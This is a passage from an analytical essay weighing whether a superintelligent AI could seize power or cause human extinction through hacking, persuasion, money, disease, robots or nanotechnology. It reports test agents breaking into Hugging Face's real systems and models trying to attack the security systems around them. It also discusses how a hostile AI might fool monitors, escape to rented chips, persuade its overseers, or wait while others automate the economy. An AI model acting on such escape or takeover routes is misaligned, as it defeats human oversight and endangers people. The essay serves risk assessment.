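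These statements are compatible. By December 2026 AI could find its own way through a well-protected simulated network that nobody was monitoring. None of these tests measured whether it could do so while competent people were monitoring the network, which a hostile AI would need to do, probably many times.

The gap is little reassurance, because results in this field go out of date within months. AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models beat that trend as well. The change from one model to the next can also be abrupt. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successor finished every uninterrupted run.

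OpenAI reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra three months before AISI published its test. In August it said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level of cyber capability that its safety rules define, OpenAI having rated earlier models no higher than "High". On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said Astra had reached it. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

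- It can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence included expert assessments in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI rated its own product, but it had little commercial reason to exaggerate, because the rating obliged it to add safeguards and limit access. Zero Energy closely resembles the second condition, except that the target was a simulation.

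In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI then paused part of its most advanced training for two weeks and kept one large training run on hold until 28 August. The company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which implies that the agents were running without them.

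OpenAI later tested whether models given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a good sign about Astra's behaviour, but the test did not measure what a model with Astra's skills would do if it were hostile.

The damage so far has been limited. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. Such an outage is a serious nuisance, and may be much worse for people waiting for money, but it is far less harmful than something that kills ten million people.

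### Persuading people

People have hands, keys and authority, so an AI that could reliably persuade them would need fewer break-ins and no robots. It still wouldn't control them, because someone who agrees to help can change their mind, do the job badly or tell a colleague.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with a total of 18,978 conversations, that tested whether current AI is more persuasive than highly skilled human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

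To give the human debaters a fair chance, the researchers offered them prizes of up to £1,000, let them choose the proposals, and paid them to do research beforehand, which took about eight hours on average. AI still beat every group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
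| The best from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how well each of their earlier conversations had gone, and could look up what the AI would have said in their place. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points. Across the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

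The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were bad at noticing which claims were false.

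So these models resemble a well-briefed advocate who types faster than any person could, rather than the manipulators in some takeover stories who can change anyone's mind with a single sentence. A superintelligence might be entirely different, but it would still have the advantage of speed, which people can't train themselves to match.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

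#### From a conversation to an institution

I think most readers would say the experiments give only limited support to the claim that an AI could bend governments, armies or companies to its will, and they would have good reasons. Nobody in the experiments argued the other side, whereas an official who brings a surprising proposal to a meeting will find colleagues who object to it, perhaps with AI help of their own. The participants had signed up and were earning about £12 an hour. It would be harder for a stranger to get a minister's attention for 14 minutes. Handing over part of a £1 windfall is also much easier than breaking the law or betraying an employer.

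The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

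Small, lasting shifts can still matter when they affect enough people, and a shift of a couple of points could decide a close election if AI reached most voters. However, the experiments didn't measure votes, and an AI that helped a candidate win wouldn't necessarily control her afterwards. More importantly, many institutions will choose to use AI. An AI that staff consult every day already has their attention and perhaps their trust, which a stranger would find hardest to get. The researchers warn that a misaligned AI might use persuasion on the people whose job is to check it. The experiments involved only strangers, so they provide little direct evidence about working relationships like these, but their main limits look less reassuring for an AI adviser than for an AI sending unsolicited messages.

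An AI might also need only one useful person inside an institution. If it could approach thousands of people, it could succeed even if very few agreed to help. But each additional approach increases the risk of exposure. If, to use invented figures, one person in 1,000 would agree to do something seriously wrong and one in 100 would report the approach, the AI could expect ten reports for every helper. This risk makes skill at persuasion less useful to an AI that has to keep its existence or intentions secret.

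### Getting money and hiring help

Money would let an AI buy computing power, services and human labour without breaking into anything or changing anyone's mind. Many people will do an ordinary job for a stranger at the usual wage, and they don't need to share the employer's aims or even know them.

An AI would still need somewhere to keep the money. Banks ask who owns an account and can freeze it, and people notice when their money is stolen. Some purchases would also require more than money, because reputable laboratories and arms manufacturers vet their customers.

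The donation experiment gives one measurement of how much money an AI can raise, and the sums are modest. At 21 pence a conversation, raising £1,000 would take about 4,700 conversations, or nearly 800 hours. A model can hold many conversations at once, so the hours are less of a problem than finding 4,700 people willing to give their own money to someone less well known than Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can raise more than professionals for a charity people already know, when the donations come from money the researchers have just handed out.

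Running a business requires other abilities. The AI would have to choose something to sell, deal with suppliers who let it down and customers who try to cheat it, and go months without an expensive mistake. Neither a ten-minute appeal nor a successful network intrusion tests these abilities. Theft might be quicker, but the Zero Energy models only had to gain control of a research network. They didn't have to steal anything of value or turn it into spendable money before someone reversed the payment.

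An AI might not need much money to begin with, though. A median run costs $168, so $10,000 would pay for about 60 attacks of the Zero Energy kind. That price buys the model's output from a company that watches how customers use it, so money alone wouldn't give the AI a safe place to work. Still, cost seems to be a weak defence against an AI with even a small income.

The persuasion study, which recruited more than 7,000 participants through a single online platform, illustrates how easy it is to hire people remotely. But the employers were human, with university and government affiliations and an ethics committee's approval, and they only asked people to chat and answer questions. An AI pretending to be a legitimate employer would have to pass any identity checks the platform made. It could probably find people for harmless-looking tasks more easily than for dangerous-sounding ones, so its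 success would depend on how many of the tasks it needed done looked harmless.

### How separate the three are

An AI could use each of these pathways to open the others. It could break into computers to steal money, use money to hire people, and persuade or pay an employee to let it into a network that it couldn't enter alone. An AI that is very good at one of these is therefore more dangerous than that skill alone would make it. For example, an AI with no talent for business might steal the money it needed.

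It is misleading to count computers, money and people as three separate pathways. Getting money and hiring people are mostly steps towards harm, whereas breaking into computers and persuading people could do great damage more directly, for instance by disabling essential services or worsening a crisis between nuclear powers. But all of them would fail if the AI lacked the computing power to run, or if someone who could shut it down realised in time what it was doing. In the earlier arithmetic, they are therefore closer to pathways that succeed or fail together than to independent ones.

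An AI can meet the first of these needs by staying where it is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to steal computing power, because they were already running in an OpenAI test. But if a hostile AI stays where it is, its developer can watch it. For Astra, OpenAI uses automatic monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorised. A superintelligence might learn to hide from such monitors, but it would have to fool them constantly, starting before it had any resources of its own.

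If it escaped instead, it would have to find somewhere else to run. The largest models need specialised chips, most of which are in data centres whose owners measure usage and bill for it. An AI that took over an ordinary office network would gain hundreds of computers, but probably none that could run it well. Renting the right machines requires money and a plausible identity, and stealing time on them means using equipment that someone else is paying for and may try to reclaim. Finding suitable machines would be difficult but not impossible, and an AI that failed to do so would lose all three pathways at once.

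The spread of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, weakens this protection. In July 2026 AISI found that a leading open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security. No developer can watch every copy of such a model or switch them all off. A hostile copy would still need the chips, but other copies in the same data centre might be doing legitimate work. The data centre's owner would have to tell them apart by what they did.

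## Pathways through disease, weapons and machines

Ten million deaths would be a catastrophe by the definition given earlier, but more than 99.8% of humanity would survive. Extinction is much harder to cause, because a small group of survivors could rebuild the population. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks a few thousand people might be enough. If the figure is 5,000, an attacker would have to kill all but one person in every 1.7 million, and the last people left would be the hardest to reach.

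Breaking into a network or persuading an official doesn't usually kill anyone directly. To kill on this scale, an AI would need something physical, such as a disease, a weapon or a large number of machines.

### An attempt to show that extinction is impossible

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer explains their method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to disprove this by examining whether an AI could kill everyone, without considering whether it would want to.

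One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it, because the team might have missed something. The team examined three threats that people often describe as existential. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion on each.

| Threat | Main obstacle to killing everyone | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
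| Nuclear weapons | People are too dispersed, and the world has too few warheads | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves | Unable to say whether extinction is likely, but unable to rule it out |
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | Somebody would notice manufacturing on that scale | A "true extinction threat", though how AI would help cause it is unclear |

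The nuclear finding holds even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer argues that the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and that there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland. He also points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought that pathogens with nearly total lethality were probably possible, which left the isolated communities as the main difficulty.

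Ordinary climate change wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. Vermeer estimates that a quantity of these gases smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic could do it, though that is still an enormous amount to make in secret.

Vermeer concludes that all of these scenarios would be "immensely challenging to carry out" but that extinction is possible. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the team had hoped to show that no extinction scenario exists and managed this for only one of the three threats. The report calls geoengineering a "potential falsification" of that hypothesis.

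In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, points out that RAND's report takes seriously the possibility that an AI could deceive the people who can order a nuclear launch, or gain control of the weapons itself. RAND does not consider these risks existential because it expects some people to survive a nuclear winter, but a nuclear war could still kill many times ten million people.

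Other RAND researchers have been more optimistic about avoiding such a war. According to a RAND newsletter, Zachary Burdette and three colleagues looked at six ways AI might contribute to a major war and judged that none was likely to start one directly. They trust in nuclear deterrence, human oversight and leaders' tendency to calm a crisis. These are good reasons to expect governments to avoid a war that none of them wants, but they are weaker if a superintelligence is deliberately feeding those governments false information.

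#### How safe isolation would be

The main obstacle in RAND's pathogen case is reaching isolated people, and COVID-19 suggests that isolation may not protect them. RAND's *The New Bioweapons* notes that the virus reached Antarctic research stations and isolated Amazonian tribes. It spread that far without anyone directing it. But many people kept travelling because they thought the risk to them was small, and they would presumably take more care if a disease were killing nearly everyone who caught it.

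*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, another study described by RAND, covers a "silent" pathogen that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, so a village that closed its roads after the first reported deaths might already be infected. The study recommends detection systems that can find pathogens not specified in advance, and stocks of respirators and air cleaners. It also recommends protecting the people who keep water, power, transport and hospitals working, because losing them could turn an epidemic into a general collapse.

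Officials and specialists reached a similar view about early warning in ten exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). The exercises involved 119 participants and began with the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped create. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Their view of how severe the threat was depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" for existing biological threats or as a "game changer".

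### What an AI would need

RAND's team identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer says that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. They are common premises in the sense used earlier, so a wider choice of weapons can't make up for a missing one. This discussion grants the objective. If the AI has an 80% chance of meeting each of the other three requirements, given that it has met the ones before, its chance of meeting all of them is about 51%. The 80% is only an illustration, and a superintelligence might do much better.

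The first requirement is the most doubtful. RAND's team thought that nobody would cause extinction through any of the three threats without intending to. But an AI that was indifferent to people might cause it unintentionally, by covering the land with power stations and factories until people had nowhere to grow food. RAND did not test that possibility.

The last requirement applies even to an AI that doesn't care about its own survival. Once society started to collapse, the AI would still have to find and kill the remaining isolated groups. If it caused a terrible plague and then lost power a month later, the result would be a catastrophe, but enough people could well survive for humanity to recover.

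### One threat at a time

RAND judged each threat mainly by whether it could kill everyone on its own. According to the multiple pathways argument, an AI could choose among threats or use several together, so it might kill everyone even if each threat alone would probably fall short.

Suppose a disease kills all but one person in 10,000, leaving 830,000 people, and a second attack would by itself spare one in 100, or 83 million. Neither alone comes close to extinction. But if the second attack kills survivors of the first at the same rate, only 8,300 people are left, which is close to Vermeer's minimum.

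This calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because the two attacks would tend to spare the same people. Someone who survives a plague by living on a remote island is also far from most nuclear targets. The AI would have to find the survivors and aim the second attack at them. Using more weapons could also destroy the power lines and data centres the AI needs. So combining threats makes extinction more likely only if the extra damage to people outweighs the damage to the AI.

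According to The Sociable, the RAND report acknowledges that a capable attacker might well combine methods, and that a disease could then be less lethal and still lead to extinction. The report adds that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. These remarks make its case-by-case findings less reassuring, but they are not a test of combined methods.

The Existential Risk Observatory makes two further objections. One is that RAND gives no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods people already know about. This is true, although one reader replied that anyone making this objection should offer an example of another method. The possibility of unforeseeable inventions makes it hard to rule out extinction, but it does not show how likely extinction is.

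The other objection is that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. Conquerors rarely kill all their subjects. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

This seems right about the order in which things might happen. Taking control would be easier than causing extinction, and an AI that ruled people could make them keep its power stations running. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their towns the same week, and the occupation ended five years later. The example shows that a government may give up long before its people are dead. It doesn't show how an AI without soldiers would enforce its orders, or how it would keep power permanently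 when the people maintaining it had good reason to sabotage it.

### AI and laboratory novices

Any attack using disease would need somebody or something to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with such work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 had access to the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters for dangerous subjects turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

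In the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks together modelled the process of producing a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The study mainly measured how many of them completed the three central tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
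| Completed the task where AI seemed to help most | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result. But the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect in either direction. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results from all the tasks, using a method they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. At 21 of the 22 stages tracked, a larger proportion of people with AI than without it reached that stage.

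Over the weeks, participants using AI came to think it helped them less than they had first believed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource. People who used AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most specialised design work.

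The trial does not rule out a biological attack by a superintelligence. It tested mid-2025 models, which newer ones have since surpassed, and the people using them were beginners. Beginners may not know what to ask, may not recognise a wrong answer, and may fumble the lab work even when the answer is right. A superintelligence would by definition be better than any human biologist at the mental part of the work, and it could look for experienced people to do the physical part.

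The trial is better evidence about the present danger of amateurs getting dangerous help from AI. But it also found that good scores on written biology tests did not turn into a large advantage in a laboratory, which gives some support to the more general point that even a superintelligence would need some way to get the physical work done well. It would probably also have to wait for slow experiments.

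### Replacing the people who keep the machines running

An AI depends on people in a way that a virus or a warhead doesn't. Its data centres need electricity, cooling and people to replace failed parts. The factories that make advanced chips rely on specialised equipment, very pure materials, skilled engineers and suppliers in many countries. The Sociable quotes RAND's view that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

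So an AI that wanted to outlive humanity would first need to have replacements ready for these people. It might not need to replace the entire world economy, because chips can run for years and a world without people would contain plenty of spare computers and solar panels. But before this equipment wore out, the AI would need a group of machines able to repair one another, make their own replacements and expand. Nobody knows how small such a group could be, but it would be very large if it had to include a working chip industry.

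A superintelligence could use robots to attack people. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, count millions of robots already in use, including drones, self-driving vehicles, and machines in homes and businesses. They worry that robots could become so widespread and capable that a single software update could turn millions of them into attackers. Robots already outnumber the US federal government's civilian and military employees, so officials would struggle to deal with a coordinated attack.

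However, turning robots against people is much easier than using them to replace people. A hijacked car can cause a crash, but replacing the people who mend electrical transformers would take machines that move around easily, handle many kinds of object and cope with unfamiliar faults. In September 2025, Vermeer and colleagues described the market for humanoid robots as still young, with many of its leading firms in China. Developers were training general-purpose AI models to control robots, but still had many problems to solve before this was practical. Vermeer and colleagues considered it plausible that somebody would build a generally capable robot in the near future. They also quoted another organisation's 2024 judgement that widespread use of humanoid robots within a decade was looking "increasingly feasible".

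This pathway is slow, but the AI might not have to do much of the work itself. Companies want robots because they expect to be short of workers, so people may build an automated economy for ordinary commercial reasons. A hostile AI could behave well and wait while RAND's fourth requirement became easier to meet every year, and there would be no attack yet for anyone to notice. As robots took over repair work, fewer people would know how to do it, which would make it harder for humanity to recover from a disaster or to manage without the machines.

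People would have plenty of time to see factories automating, but most would regard it as progress, and the hostile intention behind it would stay hidden. Vermeer and colleagues recommend making robots more specialised, setting security standards, and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. Specialised robots would make it harder for an AI to do without people, but they would also be less useful to the businesses that buy them. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that few such restrictions would leave a country's economic competitiveness intact.

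### Molecular nanotechnology

Yudkowsky has long proposed that an AI could do without human industry sooner by using molecular nanotechnology, the machines in his 2008 scenario that build things atom by atom. If these machines could copy themselves, the AI would not need to wait for robots and factories. The first few machines could make more, and those could make whatever the AI wanted, including a weapon against people. This is probably the most disputed pathway.

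Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on biology. Every living cell is full of molecular machines that build other molecules, and cells copy themselves using common materials, so self-copying machinery on this scale is possible. Evolution produced it by blind trial and error, keeping only changes that were useful at each step. An intelligent designer doesn't need every intermediate step to be useful and can use materials that evolution never had, as people did when they built aircraft that fly faster than any bird. Yudkowsky thinks designed machines could be far stronger than those in cells, so he sees biology as a minimum for what is possible.

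The argument shows that some self-copying molecular machines are possible, but not that very different kinds are possible or that anyone could design them quickly. Cells work in water, at moderate temperatures, with soft materials that constantly jostle one another. A machine that placed individual atoms in a rigid structure would have to solve different problems. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a sceptical post about self-replicating nanomachines, includes the objection that controlling atoms in this way would require something much like an enzyme, one of the molecules that already do this job in cells.

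#### What titotal found

Yudkowsky's best-known version of the scenario involves "diamondoid bacteria". In *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots*, titotal (2023), a blogger and computational physicist, looked into the science behind the phrase with help from Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. Titotal found that it was not a scientific term, and the earliest use he could find online was a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. The phrase did have a real line of research behind it, which began with the engineer Eric Drexler. In 1991 Drexler proposed shrinking factory methods to the scale of molecules.

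In the early 2000s the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, tried to work out how to build such a factory out of diamond-like materials. They planned first to demonstrate that they could position atoms mechanically, then to build complex structures, then to do many such operations at once, and finally to build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to complete the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

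The group was far behind this schedule. As far as titotal could tell, it had published only theoretical or computational work. He saw no obvious faults in the papers he skimmed, and he noted that the group had much less money than it wanted. Its slow progress is therefore only weak evidence that the goal is impossible, but it is better evidence that the early stages are hard and that a superintelligence could not simply look up the answer.

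Readers argued about how much this matters for a superintelligence. One complained that titotal had mainly assessed what human researchers could do in the near future, which is not what Yudkowsky was claiming. Titotal replied that the physical difficulties were obviously relevant to whether an AI could overcome them. Accurate simulations of small numbers of atoms can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer, and one commenter suspected that an AI would need nanotechnology to get enough computing power to invent nanotechnology. Another thought an AI could wait weeks or months for simulations to finish, provided nobody noticed.

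#### What is lost without it

titotal never claimed to have refuted the whole case for worrying about AI, and striking out one pathway obviously doesn't refute the others. But it ought to count for something. A commenter on his post compared the situation to someone who keeps warning that a ship's boilers will explode and who, when an expert shows that the boilers are fine, says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The ship may still sink, but the listener should now be a little less worried. Someone else answered that the real prediction was sabotage, and that the boilers were only an example of what a saboteur might do.

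The first commenter's argument is stronger. As another reader pointed out, if ten examples chosen for their plausibility all failed, almost everyone would become less confident that the saboteur could succeed, so one failure should reduce our confidence slightly. The reduction should be larger if the failed example was one of the best available, and Yudkowsky had offered nanotechnology as a minimum estimate of what a superintelligence could do.

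The earlier example with easy and hard worlds shows how large the effect might be. Blocking one of the five pathways lowered the total from 56% to 50%. Discovering that the pathway was never going to work would instead lower it from 56% to 44%, because the discovery also makes a hard world more likely. This assumes that nanotechnology is a typical pathway and that its failure is evidence about whether the others would work.

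But nanotechnology is unusual because it would provide both a weapon and a replacement for human industry. A plague might kill people quickly but leave the AI with nobody to maintain it. An economy run by robots could maintain the AI, but it would take years to build, in full view of people who might stop it. Without nanotechnology, an AI that wanted to survive humanity's extinction would have to keep people alive and working until it could manage without them.

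Some defenders of the idea reply that an AI wouldn't need diamond-like machines, because heavily engineered organisms could do enough damage. This reply may be right, but it makes nanotechnology another version of the disease pathway. It also gives up most of what made nanotechnology distinctive, since an organism that can kill people can't necessarily make computer chips.

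## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Molecular nanotechnology appeals to advocates because it would let an AI turn a design into a physical object almost at once. Every other pathway needs a slower version of this step. All of them depend on the premise that a side with a large enough advantage in thinking can use it to gain control over the physical and social world before others can respond. If that premise is false, the number of pathways hardly matters.

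The premise that a large enough gap in ability brings greater power doesn't require a superintelligence to be practically unbounded in power. The AI only has to overcome the defences it meets, and do so in time. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the limits of superintelligence, observes that people often assume its power would be practically unbounded. Mass death requires even less than the premise does, since an AI could kill many people without controlling anything afterwards. But nobody has said how large the gap must be, which makes the premise hard to test. An advocate can answer any counterexample by saying that the gap was too small.

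The claim that greater intelligence brings greater power also needs a definition of intelligence that leaves power out. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. He later realized that this definition made Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Power is the ability to make things happen in the world, directly or through other people, so a physicist who goes to prison loses most of her power without becoming less intelligent.

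The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split intelligence into capability and power, and deny that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect people and organisations to keep control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing AI. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who fear superintelligence tend to think a more capable AI will inevitably be more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions and incentives can prevent greater capability from bringing greater power.

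### Many kinds of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that intelligence is a bundle of abilities that nobody can rank on one scale. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do. Kelly also doubts that one mind could be best at everything, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another, and after two centuries of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

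The premise doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, though he is probably right that there isn't one. A decathlete who beats you in all ten events is the better athlete, even though no natural unit measures both javelin throwing and hurdling. The definition of superintelligence used here requires an AI to be far ahead at almost every mental task, taken one at a time. Trade-offs may not prevent this, because a general system can pass a job to a specialised program, as a person uses a calculator.

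*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* starts from a view much like Kelly's and reaches a conclusion that challenges both sides of the debate. An AI with uneven abilities may fail at something obvious and still have outstanding general intelligence. But excelling at one kind of test doesn't show broad ability either, so an AI's success in mathematics is poor evidence that it could run a conspiracy.

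Kelly also asks why human beings couldn't already be at or near the maximum possible intelligence. Few people on either side of the debate think we are. Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer, ridiculed the fear of superintelligence in a 2016 talk, *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, but he saw no reason to think we are near the limit. He said the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people, or sixty thousand times. If it is only twice as smart, the premise is hard to defend, unless greater speed or numbers can make up the difference.

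### Cats, emus and presidents

Ceglowski also argued that greater intelligence doesn't always bring the power to control others. Stephen Hawking could spend his life studying how cats behave and still be unable to talk his cat into its carrier if it didn't want to go. An AI on a server would likewise have to persuade people to do what it wanted, because it would have no body. Having a body might not be enough either. Einstein, whom Ceglowski describes as burly, would have to wrestle the cat, and his knowledge of physics wouldn't help. Even organised groups can fail. In the 1930s Australia sent soldiers with machine guns against its emus, but the birds scattered and the soldiers gave up.

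Ceglowski's examples are funny, but people do get their cats to the vet. Hawking could presumably have asked one of his assistants to help. The emus won their war, but Australians kept farming. People, unlike cats, can also be hired, and they follow emailed instructions from strangers every day. Ceglowski doubts that a mind far above ours could think like a human, any more than we can think like a cat. But today's AI systems learned from human writing, and in the 2026 persuasion experiments they changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did. He is still right that a superintelligence without a body would need others to do physical tasks for it.

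Patel's objection is harder to answer. He points out that physicists don't run the world, and that the people who do are not the best at abstract reasoning. In his view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Companies are training AI to be good at valuable tasks such as coding, but Patel doubts that this gives it power.

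*AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, a 2022 essay by Barak and Edelman, cites figures from tests the Swedish army gave to young men, who later went into various occupations.

| Occupation | Average test score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
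| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average head of a large company did better than about 80% of men, and the average doctor better than about 88%. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

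But among the chief executives, those who run bigger companies score higher, so intelligence may help even at the top. More importantly, the averages in the table all lie within one standard deviation of each other. They are evidence about small differences between people who each have one body and one working life, and we can't learn much from them about a far larger gap or about a mind that can copy itself.

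Patel thinks intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than one AI to outwit the world. One reader replied that thousands of nearly identical copies could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense, and cooperate with one another from the start. The copies would still need people's cooperation at first. Stalin relied on a senior party office and years of making and breaking alliances, as well as on intelligence, to gain power. An AI might take a similar route, but it would need time and a position of trust to start from.

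### Strength in numbers

AI might not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them if there were enough copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He imagined an AI that could do everything a remote worker could do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one could immediately run an enormous number of copies.

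His estimate uses figures based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, which forecast how much computing human-level AI would need. He assumed that the AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing one by the other gives the total running time that the training budget would buy:

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{operations}}{10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}$$

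The same computing power could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the number of people who worked at Intel or Google, and about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. Karnofsky regarded this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could find ways to run more copies on each one.

Karnofsky's result depends heavily on his inputs. He assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that the computing power used for training would be ten times the report's central estimate of what would be available in 2036. With the central estimate for both, the result would be about 3 million copies. Karnofsky points out that the report's central assumptions about how much training an AI would need imply even more copies than his own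 assumptions do, though at a later date.

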